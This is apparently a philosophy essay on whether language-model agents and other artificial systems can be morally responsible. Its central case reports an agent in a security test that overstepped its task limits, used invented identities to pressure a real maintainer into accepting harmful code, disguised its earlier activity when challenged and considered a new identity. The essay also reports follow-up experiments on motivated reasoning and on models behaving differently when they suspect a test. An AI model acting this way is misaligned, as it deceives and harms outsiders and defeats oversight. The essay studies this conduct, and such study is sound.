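The trading bot is like the person with the rulebook, but it also doesn't recognise the reasons behind the rules. It lacks abilities that Hills describes. It has the conclusion that it must not buy the drug maker's shares, but it can't give the reason, which is that the bank knows about the takeover and the sellers don't. It also couldn't infer the conclusion from that reason, because it relies entirely on the list. It buys the small laboratory's shares even though the case is similar.

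Semler likewise says that cash machines and simple chatbots aren't moral agents. She leaves open whether companies are, but says that if they aren't, it won't be because they lack consciousness. A company whose board can discuss the laboratory, see that rule 14 should cover it and change the rule plausibly has all four capacities. The department of three clerks with a printed list does not plausibly have them, although each clerk has all four individually.

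In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. One might say, for instance, that a small child who hits his sister does something wrong but isn't yet fully responsible for it. This distinction allows for an agent between the bot and the bank, one that can act wrongly without being responsible, but it doesn't lower the standard for blame.

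### Whether these conditions are new

On the weak reading of judgment, Semler's capacities add to List and Pettit's conditions and exclude all four machines. On the strong reading, the conditions already require nearly everything on her list. They apply only to agents, so they presuppose action. Applying norms to unfamiliar cases requires moral concepts and Hills's ability to handle similar cases. Taking up an objection involves following somebody else's explanation, and giving reasons involves supplying one's own. Changing what one does because of a moral reason is relevant control on Pettit's version. Semler's list mainly makes the strong reading easier to test, because it divides one vague requirement into abilities that we can observe an agent having or lacking.

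Self-understanding looks more like an added condition. Suppose a program reviews accidents in a harbour and can discuss who was at fault, consider objections and revise its verdict. It also operates one of the harbour's cranes and appears in the accident reports as "operator 7", but nothing in the program connects that name with itself. It concludes that operator 7 was wrong to swing loads over the footpath, then does so again that afternoon. The program may understand morality well enough, but it doesn't recognise that its own criticism applies to it.

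But the original conditions exclude this program too. They require an agent to make judgments about its own options and, on Pettit's version, to be able to choose accordingly. The program judges what operator 7 should do without recognising that operator 7's options are its own, so the judgment can't guide what it does with the crane. Recognising oneself as the one addressed is therefore part of judgment and control, and so is the ability to treat one's own commitments as reasons.

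Spelled out this way, the strong reading risks excluding people who are in fact responsible, because many people can't explain their moral judgments well. Semler cites Paulina Sliwa, who objects that accounts like Hills's confuse having moral understanding with being able to put it into words. Semler also rejects Wallach and Vallor's definition, on which a moral agent has a "holistic, integrated, and richly embodied" grasp of moral life, because it isn't clear that most human beings have such a grasp. The abilities should therefore count even in a modest form. Suppose a sailor can't state any principle, but says that people could drown if the doors stay open and goes back to check them when somebody reminds him. He understands enough to be blamed if he fails to check them.

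## Language-model agents and the original three conditions

Nobody can reason with the simple machines, but it seems possible to reason with a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text, and it will discuss the purpose of a rule with anyone who asks. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act as well as talk and can carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026, one of these agents did something that most people would readily blame a human for doing.

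### A test that reached a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. The Institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most the models could do. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic.

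In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It used several invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The Institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

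Nobody had instructed the agent either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within its intended limits, but agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The Institute couldn't say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. During the test, the agent called them "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

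To show that the agent met the condition of normative significance, we need evidence that the situation mattered morally and that the agent had another option. The situation mattered morally because the agent tried to deceive a real person, the maintainer. If the agent mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise, that mistake bears on the agent's judgment, just as not knowing that a bottle is mislabelled bears on a nurse's judgment.

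The agent also had other options, since it could have kept to the simulated network or given up. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and none in the other 34. Anthropic also replayed the serious case from a particular point. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The situation therefore would not lead every capable agent to attack.

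### What Dai concluded in 2024

Dai applied List and Pettit's conditions to language models before agents of this kind were common. She thinks it reasonable to count a highly capable language model as an agent in their sense. It represents the world through what it has learned and the text in front of it, gets its goals from the user's prompt and the later stages of training, and acts by producing text.

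Dai finds it arguable that the model faces a normatively significant choice whenever it could produce either a better or a worse text, and that it can judge which is better. Her main doubt is about control, because a model can write that one action is better than another without being able to do either. It does control what it writes, but that control could make it responsible only for individual pieces of text, not for the broader patterns of harm they may add up to.

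Much of this doubt no longer applies now that language models can use tools. When a language model runs as an agent, some of the text it produces is commands that other software carries out. The Mythos 5 agent used such commands to create accounts, send messages and propose code as part of one plan. If it was responsible for anything, it was responsible for the plan and not just for separate sentences. A single agent still has no control over harm that builds up across millions of other people's conversations.

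Dai's other point about control still holds. An agent that can write that an action is wrong may be unable to refrain from it, even if it has all the tools it needs.

### Arguing with an agent about rule 14

Suppose the bank replaces its trading bot's compliance filter with a language-model agent. The bank gives the agent the restricted list, tells it about the secret takeover and lets it hold or release orders. The agent holds the order for the drug maker's shares, as the filter did. But it can also notice that the small laboratory depends on the drug maker and hold the order for the laboratory's shares, although the laboratory isn't on the list. When a trader says at eleven o'clock that the takeover is now public, the agent can check the announcement and release the drug maker order. If someone asks why it held the order, it can explain that the sellers didn't know what the bank knew.

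Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models are moral agents but accepts that they generate sophisticated moral arguments and normative judgments that suit the context. The agent appears to meet the strong reading of judgment, since it applies a norm to an unfamiliar case, responds to an objection, revises its view and gives a reason. The bot could do none of this, so List and Pettit can't exclude the agent on the ground that excluded the bot.

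The evidence on how well language models reason about moral questions is mixed. Dai cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 scored in the range of a graduate student on a psychological test of moral development. Keshet cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found amplified cognitive biases in the moral decisions of language models. Bias alone doesn't disqualify a model, since people are biased too and remain responsible. Unstable answers are a more serious problem. If the agent held an order on Monday but released it on Tuesday only because the trader had worded the request differently, its decision would depend on something that isn't a reason for releasing the order.

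A good test of conversability should therefore include bad objections. The agent should give way when the trader shows that the secret is already public, but not when the trader insists that the order is urgent. An agent that gave way in both cases would be easier to talk to than the filter, but it would be responding to pressure rather than reasons.

### Whether the answers are commitments

Keshet thinks that even excellent answers would not be enough for moral responsibility, because a morally responsible agent must be able to undertake commitments. To do that, it must be able to regard its actions as its own and have what he calls intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states are about something for the agent itself.

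The thought "there is a dog in the yard" means something to the person who has it. A thermometer reading of 22°C has only derived intentionality, because it is about the room only for the people who read it. Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer. He says they have learned statistical relations between words, and that the people who use them supply the meaning. A model may write that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding.

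Part of this argument rests on an incomplete account of training. Keshet describes models as learning to predict the next piece of a human text, and says that they don't produce text of their own during training. But developers usually add a later stage in which a model produces its own answers, or attempts whole tasks, and training reinforces the more successful ones. So a model's behaviour doesn't just reflect regularities in human writing. This doesn't show that models have commitments, though, since a chess engine can also improve by playing games and learning from its wins without being committed to anything.

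Keshet is right that random sampling is not choice. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance from several likely ones, which varies the output without making the model its author. But chance doesn't rule out control either, because an agent's judgment might still make one action far more likely than another.

A functionalist would reply that companies also have only derived intentionality. The ferry company's policy that no ship sails before somebody has checked the doors is a sentence in a document. It means something only because people read it, and the company has no separate point of view from which to understand it. If this is enough to dismiss what a language model writes, it seems enough to dismiss the company's policy too. That would be awkward for Keshet, who concludes that responsibility for language models stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.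 An institution has no intrinsic intentionality unless it somehow gets it from its members.

Keshet could say that it does, because the directors understand what the policy means, whereas nobody inside a language model understands anything. But understanding a policy isn't the same as being committed to it. The three directors in the earlier example all understand the view their company ends up with, even if most of them reject it. So the company's commitment must consist in something else, such as the board testing later decisions against the resolution and outsiders being able to hold the company to it.

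List and Pettit accept commitments whose meaning is derived, so they can't reject a model's statements on that ground alone. But they can ask whether those statements guide what the model does, as a board's resolutions guide a company. Keshet's example of the promise suggests that the statements don't, and experiments can test whether they do.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Dai objects that much research on the morality of language models consists only of asking them what someone should do in a hypothetical dilemma. Researchers could use the AISI incident to compare a model's answers with its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point just before the agent proposed its harmful code. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent's software had been replacing earlier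 text with summaries. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into one of these summaries. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real.

For each edited summary, they then let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns in some runs, simulating the responses so that nobody could be harmed. In other runs, they asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

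After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

In this respect Mythos 5 resembles the trading bot, which follows its list whatever the reason for an entry. Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs when it had an explicit ban, but information about a real victim, the reason for such a ban, made no difference to what it did. Unlike the bot, it could state the reason when asked. In Coates and Swenson's terms, its weakness was the opposite of the bot's, because it recognised the reason well but hardly reacted to it.

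Other models showed a similar gap. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

The experiment also doesn't show an agent conceding an objection and then ignoring it, because the model admitted the harm in one run and carried out the attack in another. To test that, someone would have to put the objection to the agent in the middle of its task and then let it continue. Something like this happened in the original incident, when the agent responded to a public challenge by making its earlier activity look harmless. The agent may have treated the challenge only as an obstacle to its plan, much as a chess engine moves a threatened piece, so its response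 doesn't establish that it had a guilty conscience.

### Whether it had an excuse

The judgment condition requires evidence as well as understanding, so an agent that had good reason to think its target was simulated would have an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore examined why Mythos 5 so often said that the maintainer was not a real person. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who used such an assistant could have the same file, so it was not evidence of whether the maintainer was human.

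The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. All the invalid justifications they found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", though they admit their evidence about its causes is indirect, because they don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

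People reason this way too. A trader who wants to buy the drug maker's shares may persuade himself that the takeover must be common knowledge by now. His belief doesn't excuse him, because he had the evidence and misused it. If Mythos 5 otherwise met the conditions, its belief that the maintainer was simulated would not excuse it either.

An agent would have a much better excuse if somebody had misinformed it. Anthropic has described other incidents in which the company told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. An agent in that position is more like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle, at least until it finds strong evidence that the connection is real.

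### Failing to act on a judgment

An agent that does what it says is wrong can still be fit for blame. People often do what they know is wrong, and these are among the clearest cases of blameworthy action. A ferry company is also to blame if its timetable makes its good safety policy impossible to follow. For Pettit, the question is whether the agent had the capacity to act on its judgment.

Mythos 5 could attack or refrain, which is all that the 2011 wording of the control condition literally requires. But Pettit's own version ties control to judgment, and the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 did not meet that version, at least for this task.

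To show that an agent has this kind of control, we would need to see that its moral judgment affects what it does. One way is to change the morally relevant facts, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. Mythos 5's behaviour did not change in the first experiment. Another way is to look at why agents stop. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack an outsider to solve a security challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code and, when it did not complete an attack, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

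| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
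| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect record on this measure, so they would look equally good if responsibility depended only on reliably following moral rules, as Gogoshin proposes. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked impractical, so it might well attack if it were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the task, which is closer to acting on a moral judgment.

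The reasons in the table are only indicative, though. Models often gave several at once, and what a model writes while it works may not reveal what determines its behaviour. The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would act as their developers intend, far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that refrains because it thinks researchers are watching might behave differently when it thinks they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the newer models are better aligned.

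The results still don't prove that Mythos 5 lacked the capacity to act on a moral judgment. Its response to the explicit ban shows that it could stop, but not that it could stop because of the harm. There is some evidence that models can hold back for that reason even during an attack. In some of the first experiment's attacking runs, a model considered the harm to real people, dropped its plan against one target, and later attacked the maintainer anyway. A person who spared one victim for this reason and then attacked another would find it hard to claim that they couldn't respond to such reasons at all.

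Opus 5 is a stronger candidate than Mythos 5 for meeting all three conditions. In one simulated run, it described an attack on a third party as "categorically out of scope and not something I will do." Its instructions placed one target within scope, and it worked out that a different route fell outside. If further tests showed that it reliably refrains from actions because they would harm outsiders, even when it doesn't suspect a test, List and Pettit's original conditions would give them little ground to deny that it was fit for praise, or for blame when it failed.

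### Who could answer the maintainer

Dai doubts that anyone could meaningfully hold a language model responsible. She thinks holding an agent responsible requires some action, such as a penalty, that aims to shape the agent's future behaviour. Developers can improve a model, but only if they know how it should behave. If a model already behaved as well as possible and still caused harm, they would have nothing to correct.

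Blaming an agent in Pettit's sense means asking it for an apology instead. A language-model agent can receive and answer a complaint while it is running, but the Institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Somebody could give Mythos 5 the record of the incident and ask it to apologise to the maintainer, and it would probably write a good letter. But the letter would not affect later runs unless someone used it in training or stored it where the model would read it during those runs. The executives who apologised to James Murphy, by contrast, spoke for a company with continuing procedures for changing what it did.

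Separate runs can sometimes share information. During the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Agents that share material this way could in principle also pass on a complaint and a decision to act differently. In this case they passed on ways to continue the attack, and the Institute, rather than the agents, contacted the people affected and changed how it runs its tests.

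## Language-model agents and the stricter conditions

Passing a complaint from one run of a language-model agent to the next would achieve little unless the next run recognised that the complaint was about itself. Self-understanding can mean recognising that something is about oneself, knowing one's present state, knowing one's dispositions, or taking oneself to be bound by a commitment. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models know their states and dispositions, although those two kinds of knowledge matter least for blame.

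### Knowing its own tendencies

Developers can give a model a new habit by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models could describe their new habits without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues followed up three of these tests in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller certain rewards, another to write insecure computer code, and a third to manoeuvre people into saying a secret word. Then they asked questions such as whether the model wrote secure or insecure code. With only a very small change to each model, the answers matched the habit 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for code, and 66% and 56% for two different secret words.

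This may be something simpler than knowledge of a disposition. While a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, and adding a fixed list to it can push the model towards a topic or a way of behaving. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one such push reproduced nearly the whole effect. A push towards risk might make a model choose the gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without representing anything about itself. The pushes for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may take on separate "self-aware personas" in different contexts.

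Other results are harder to explain this way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes Qwen models of several sizes that learned the randomly generated preferences of 100 characters. Even small models learned to choose well, but models began to report the learned preferences faithfully only at 32 billion parameters. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters reported them less accurately than chance, so a model can learn a preference without being able to report it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through training described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back when further training reversed the change.

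Felix Binder and colleagues reported in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. This suggests that a model has some access to itself that outsiders lack. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also cites a negative result by Song and colleagues. They found that a model's judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

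Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested ordinary dispositions instead of newly trained ones. Their nine evaluations measured, for example, how often a model gives up a correct answer in each school subject when a user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. Across twelve set-ups, including recent models from three leading laboratories, the predictions hardly correlated with the behaviour (r = 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when models were asked about capable AI agents in general, and 0.35 when Blandfort and Pawar used other models' predictions about themselves. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

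A model may therefore be able to report a strong habit that recent training gave it, yet report very little accurately about how its ordinary tendencies differ from other models'. Teaching it about those tendencies doesn't work well either. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it had behaved before.

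### Noticing a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether a model can report its present state. Lindsey found the pattern for a word by recording a Claude model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about that word, and subtracting the average activity for other words. He told the model that he might plant a thought in it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then name the planted concept.

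Across 50 words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey planted the pattern at the best place and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the standard models claimed to notice anything, so the successes weren't due to a general tendency to say yes. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and usually fails.

Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude because they have no access to its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated it with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. Depending on where they planted the concept, the Qwen model detected a planted concept in 4 to 54% of trials but named the right one in only 1 to 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

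Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, conclude that models that notice a planted thought detect that something is unusual, but not necessarily that somebody has altered their internal state. They added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for planted thoughts, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

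There is also evidence that the usual questions underestimate this ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that normally denies having planted concepts. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to them rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and where it locates it. Some models can therefore register changes in their own activity. It is still disputed whether they represent these changes as their own, but even if they do, that would only be a better version of what the self-diagnosing thermostat has.

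### Owning what it said

In the 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. They measured how changes in the model's activity affect its chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to say soccer, but it said rugby after they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby.

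They then split each concept's pattern into the part the model could put into words, usually 6 or 7% of the whole, and the rest. Swapping only the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. So what a model says it was thinking of can depend on what it was processing, which supports the first sense of self-understanding. But a model can report that it was thinking of rugby without having any view about itself. The word "damn" appeared in the model's activity when it failed to suppress a thought as instructed, which is slightly better evidence of self-monitoring.

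One of Lindsey's other tests is more relevant to blame. He inserted "bread", a word the model hadn't chosen, as its answer to a question. In the next turn, Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the answer, it accepted the word as intended. Similarly, a company might disown a strange letter on its own notepaper if its minutes didn't mention the letter, but accept it if a forger had altered the minutes too. The test gives some support to the fourth sense, since an agent that answers complaints has to distinguish its own words from words that somebody else attributed to it.

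None of these experiments tests whether a model treats a promise as a reason. The closest is a training method that Gurnee and colleagues tried, which taught a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's conduct then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the newly implanted concepts from its internal activity largely undid the improvement. What this model would say to a critic therefore affected how it acted, a link that seemed to be missing in Mythos 5. Still, the principles were general ones that the trainers chose, and holding a principle is different from having made someone a promise.

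### Which thing made the promise

Suppose the bank's compliance agent promises the compliance officer on Monday that it will check with her before releasing any order for the small laboratory's shares. On Tuesday it releases one without checking. She wants to complain that it broke its promise, but what "it" refers to isn't obvious.

The trained weights, the numbers that training fixed and that every copy of the model uses, may have made the promise. They helped produce both the promise and the release. But making the promise did not change them, and on the same day they were running for thousands of other customers. If the weights had made the promise, all those customers' agents would be bound by it and by every other promise any copy had made, including contradictory ones.

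It could instead be one running instance, which lasts for a single task. On this view no promise can outlast a run. Monday's instance ended on Monday night, so it could neither keep nor break its promise, and Tuesday's instance never made one. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) make a related point about experience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They think Claude probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time, because a conversation leaves the model's connections unchanged.

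The remaining candidate is the whole agent, including its memory and tools. If Monday's run stores the promise in a file and Tuesday's run reads it, Tuesday's run can treat the promise as its own and call the officer. This agent could survive a change of weights. If the bank switched to a newer model that read the same file and kept the same promises, the officer could hold the agent to its word, much as a lender can hold a company to a loan after the directors who signed it have all retired. Companies probably have no sense of being the same self over time either, and they rely on their records instead.

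Language models make this choice unusually hard. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, remark that it is difficult to say whether the system is the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware underneath. They compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and pictures. Such a man can keep a promise, but only by trusting his notes, so anyone who can write in them can make him believe he made a promise that he didn't. A language-model agent can lose a promise even within one long task, if the summary of its earlier text omits the promise.

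But a stored note isn't enough, because the trading bot's restricted list also lasts from one day to the next, and the bot has made no promises. The agent would have to treat the note as its own commitment, for instance by asking the officer to release it from the promise when circumstances change. Researchers could test this by giving an agent two versions of the same note, one recording its own promise and one recording another agent's, and checking whether it behaved differently. If it behaved the same way with both, the note would be working as an instruction.

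Some questions about blame concern a model's weights, and others concern a particular run. A tendency to attack outsiders belongs to the weights, and the AISI test is evidence about it. An excuse belongs to a run, since it depends on the information that run had. But blaming the weights for deceiving the maintainer would also mean blaming the many runs of Mythos 5 that took no unsanctioned actions, and the run that did deceive him has ended. Someone who blames in Pettit's sense wants the wrongdoer to be able to apologise and change, which only an agent with lasting memory could do. The AISI test involved very little lasting memory, so hardly anything that could apologise remained after the run.

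One could also treat the compliance agent as part of the bank, like a clerk. On that view, the bank made the promise and broke it, so the officer can complain to the bank regardless of what kind of thing the agent is.

### Training, feeling and guilt

The manipulation argument holds that values somebody else engineered aren't an agent's own. Training a language model resembles manipulation in some ways. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that an external measure of error drives the training, and the model never agrees to it. In other ways, training looks more like upbringing. In one method they describe, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against written principles, and further training then makes such answers more likely.

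The relevant condition may be that an agent can come to reject what it was taught, as the mercenary rejected his father's values. There is little evidence that language models can do this. Trainers can make a model harmful and then reverse the change, but it isn't known whether a model can reject a trained value because of an argument and keep rejecting it after the run ends. An agent with memory could at least record its change of mind, so here too it matters whether we assess the model alone or the agent with its memory.

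Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything, either. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available throughout the brain. They think Claude has many of the ingredients that indicate some degree of consciousness on a functional theory, although it has no body, no lasting memory of events, and little activity of its own between inputs. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the workspace involves experience. It is therefore unclear whether current models meet Véliz's condition.

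The same applies to guilt if guilt has to be painful. Words such as "panic" show up in a model's activity during safety tests, but the model may represent panic without experiencing it. Björnsson and Hess defend a functional version of guilt that doesn't require feeling but does require lasting effects, so an agent that forgets what it did wrong when the run ends can't have it.

### Responsibility as a standing

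In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that responsibility is a standing people confer on one another within a shared practice, so no experiment on a model's self-knowledge could show that the model is responsible. On this view, making a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements, and in which you bear the consequences. A language model produces sentences, but people decide whether they are correct and answer for what happens next. A more capable model would be no closer to having such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

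This helps to explain why promises from current agents seem hollow. A lender relies on a company's promise partly because the company could lose its licence or customers by breaking it. An agent with nothing to lose gives others no such reason to rely on it. If the bank gave the compliance agent powers that it could lose for breaking a promise, the agent's promises might be more credible.

As an account of who is fit to be held responsible, though, the view seems backwards, because a practice can recognise that fitness or be mistaken about it. Suppose a town refuses to let foreigners make contracts or give evidence. A foreigner who cheats her neighbour there still owes him an apology, because she understands what she did and could have refrained. If the townspeople later debate whether to change the rule, they should discuss those capacities.

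Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) go further and deny that language models are autonomous agents at all. They require an agent to produce or sustain itself, to get its norms from what it needs to survive, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three requirements. They conclude that language models fail the first two and partly fail the third, since people build and maintain the models, training sets their goals, and they respond only to prompts.

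They were writing about ChatGPT and early attempts to turn such models into agents. The third point has dated the most, since nobody prompted each step of the Mythos 5 agent's attack. The first two points don't depend on how capable a model is, but they concern a biological idea of agency that List and Pettit don't share. The bacterium shows that meeting all three requirements isn't enough for blame, and the argument doesn't explain why something that depends on others for its upkeep couldn't understand that it had wronged someone.

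### The six candidates compared

In the table, the thermostat is on the neonatal ward, the recommender keeps posts labelled hostile off the first page, and the corporation is well organised. "Contested" marks cells where philosophers disagree or the evidence is inconclusive.

| Condition | Thermostat | Chess engine | Recommender | Trading bot | Language-model agent | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
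| Normative significance | Yes, if it is an agent | Only if something serious depends on the game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judgment, weak reading | No | Yes, about legal moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judgment, strong reading | No | No | No | No | Contested | Yes |
| Control guided by judgment | No | Weak reading only | Weak reading only | Weak reading only | Contested, varies by model | Yes |
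| Knows its states and tendencies | With an added routine | With an added routine | With an added routine | With an added routine | Contested, poor on tendencies | Yes |
| Takes itself to be bound | No | No | No | No | Contested, needs lasting memory | Yes |
| Recognises itself as addressed | No | No | No | No | Contested | Yes |
| Moral understanding | No | No | No | No | Contested | Contested, but plausible |
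| Consciousness | No | No | No | No | Contested | No |
| Moral emotion | No | No | No | No | Contested | Contested |
| Values of its own | No | No | No | No | Contested | Contested |
| Standing in human practice | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Autonomy in the 2024 sense | No | No | No | No | No | Contested |

On the weak reading, List and Pettit's conditions admit the language-model agent, but they also admit the trading bot. On the strong reading, the agent's ability to discuss rule 14 counts in its favour, and the main doubt is whether its moral judgments guide its actions. Mythos 5 did badly on this and Opus 5 may do better, so the answer could differ between two agents with the same tools and instructions. Semler's capacities lead to a similar result, since the agent seems to have moral concepts but may not reliably respond to moral reasons.

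The compliance agent would probably meet a threshold that requires only some responsiveness to objections. If responsibility then comes in degrees, the agent could be to blame for ignoring the kinds of reason it can respond to and exempt from blame for ignoring the rest. Its total blame would still depend on the rule for combining its scores. On Shoemaker's view, people might be entitled to demand an answer from it but not to resent it.

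If consciousness or felt guilt were also required, we couldn't judge whether the agent qualifies until we could tell whether such systems feel. Requiring unengineered values would exclude the agent on Hakli and Mäkelä's view, though perhaps not if it could learn to reject its training. Fenoglio would exclude it until institutions give it a position. Self-understanding is the added condition that a customer, such as a bank, can do most about. The same model could fail it in a chat window and come closer to meeting it in an agent whose memory records its promises. A bank that clears this memory every night also prevents anyone from holding the agent to those promises.
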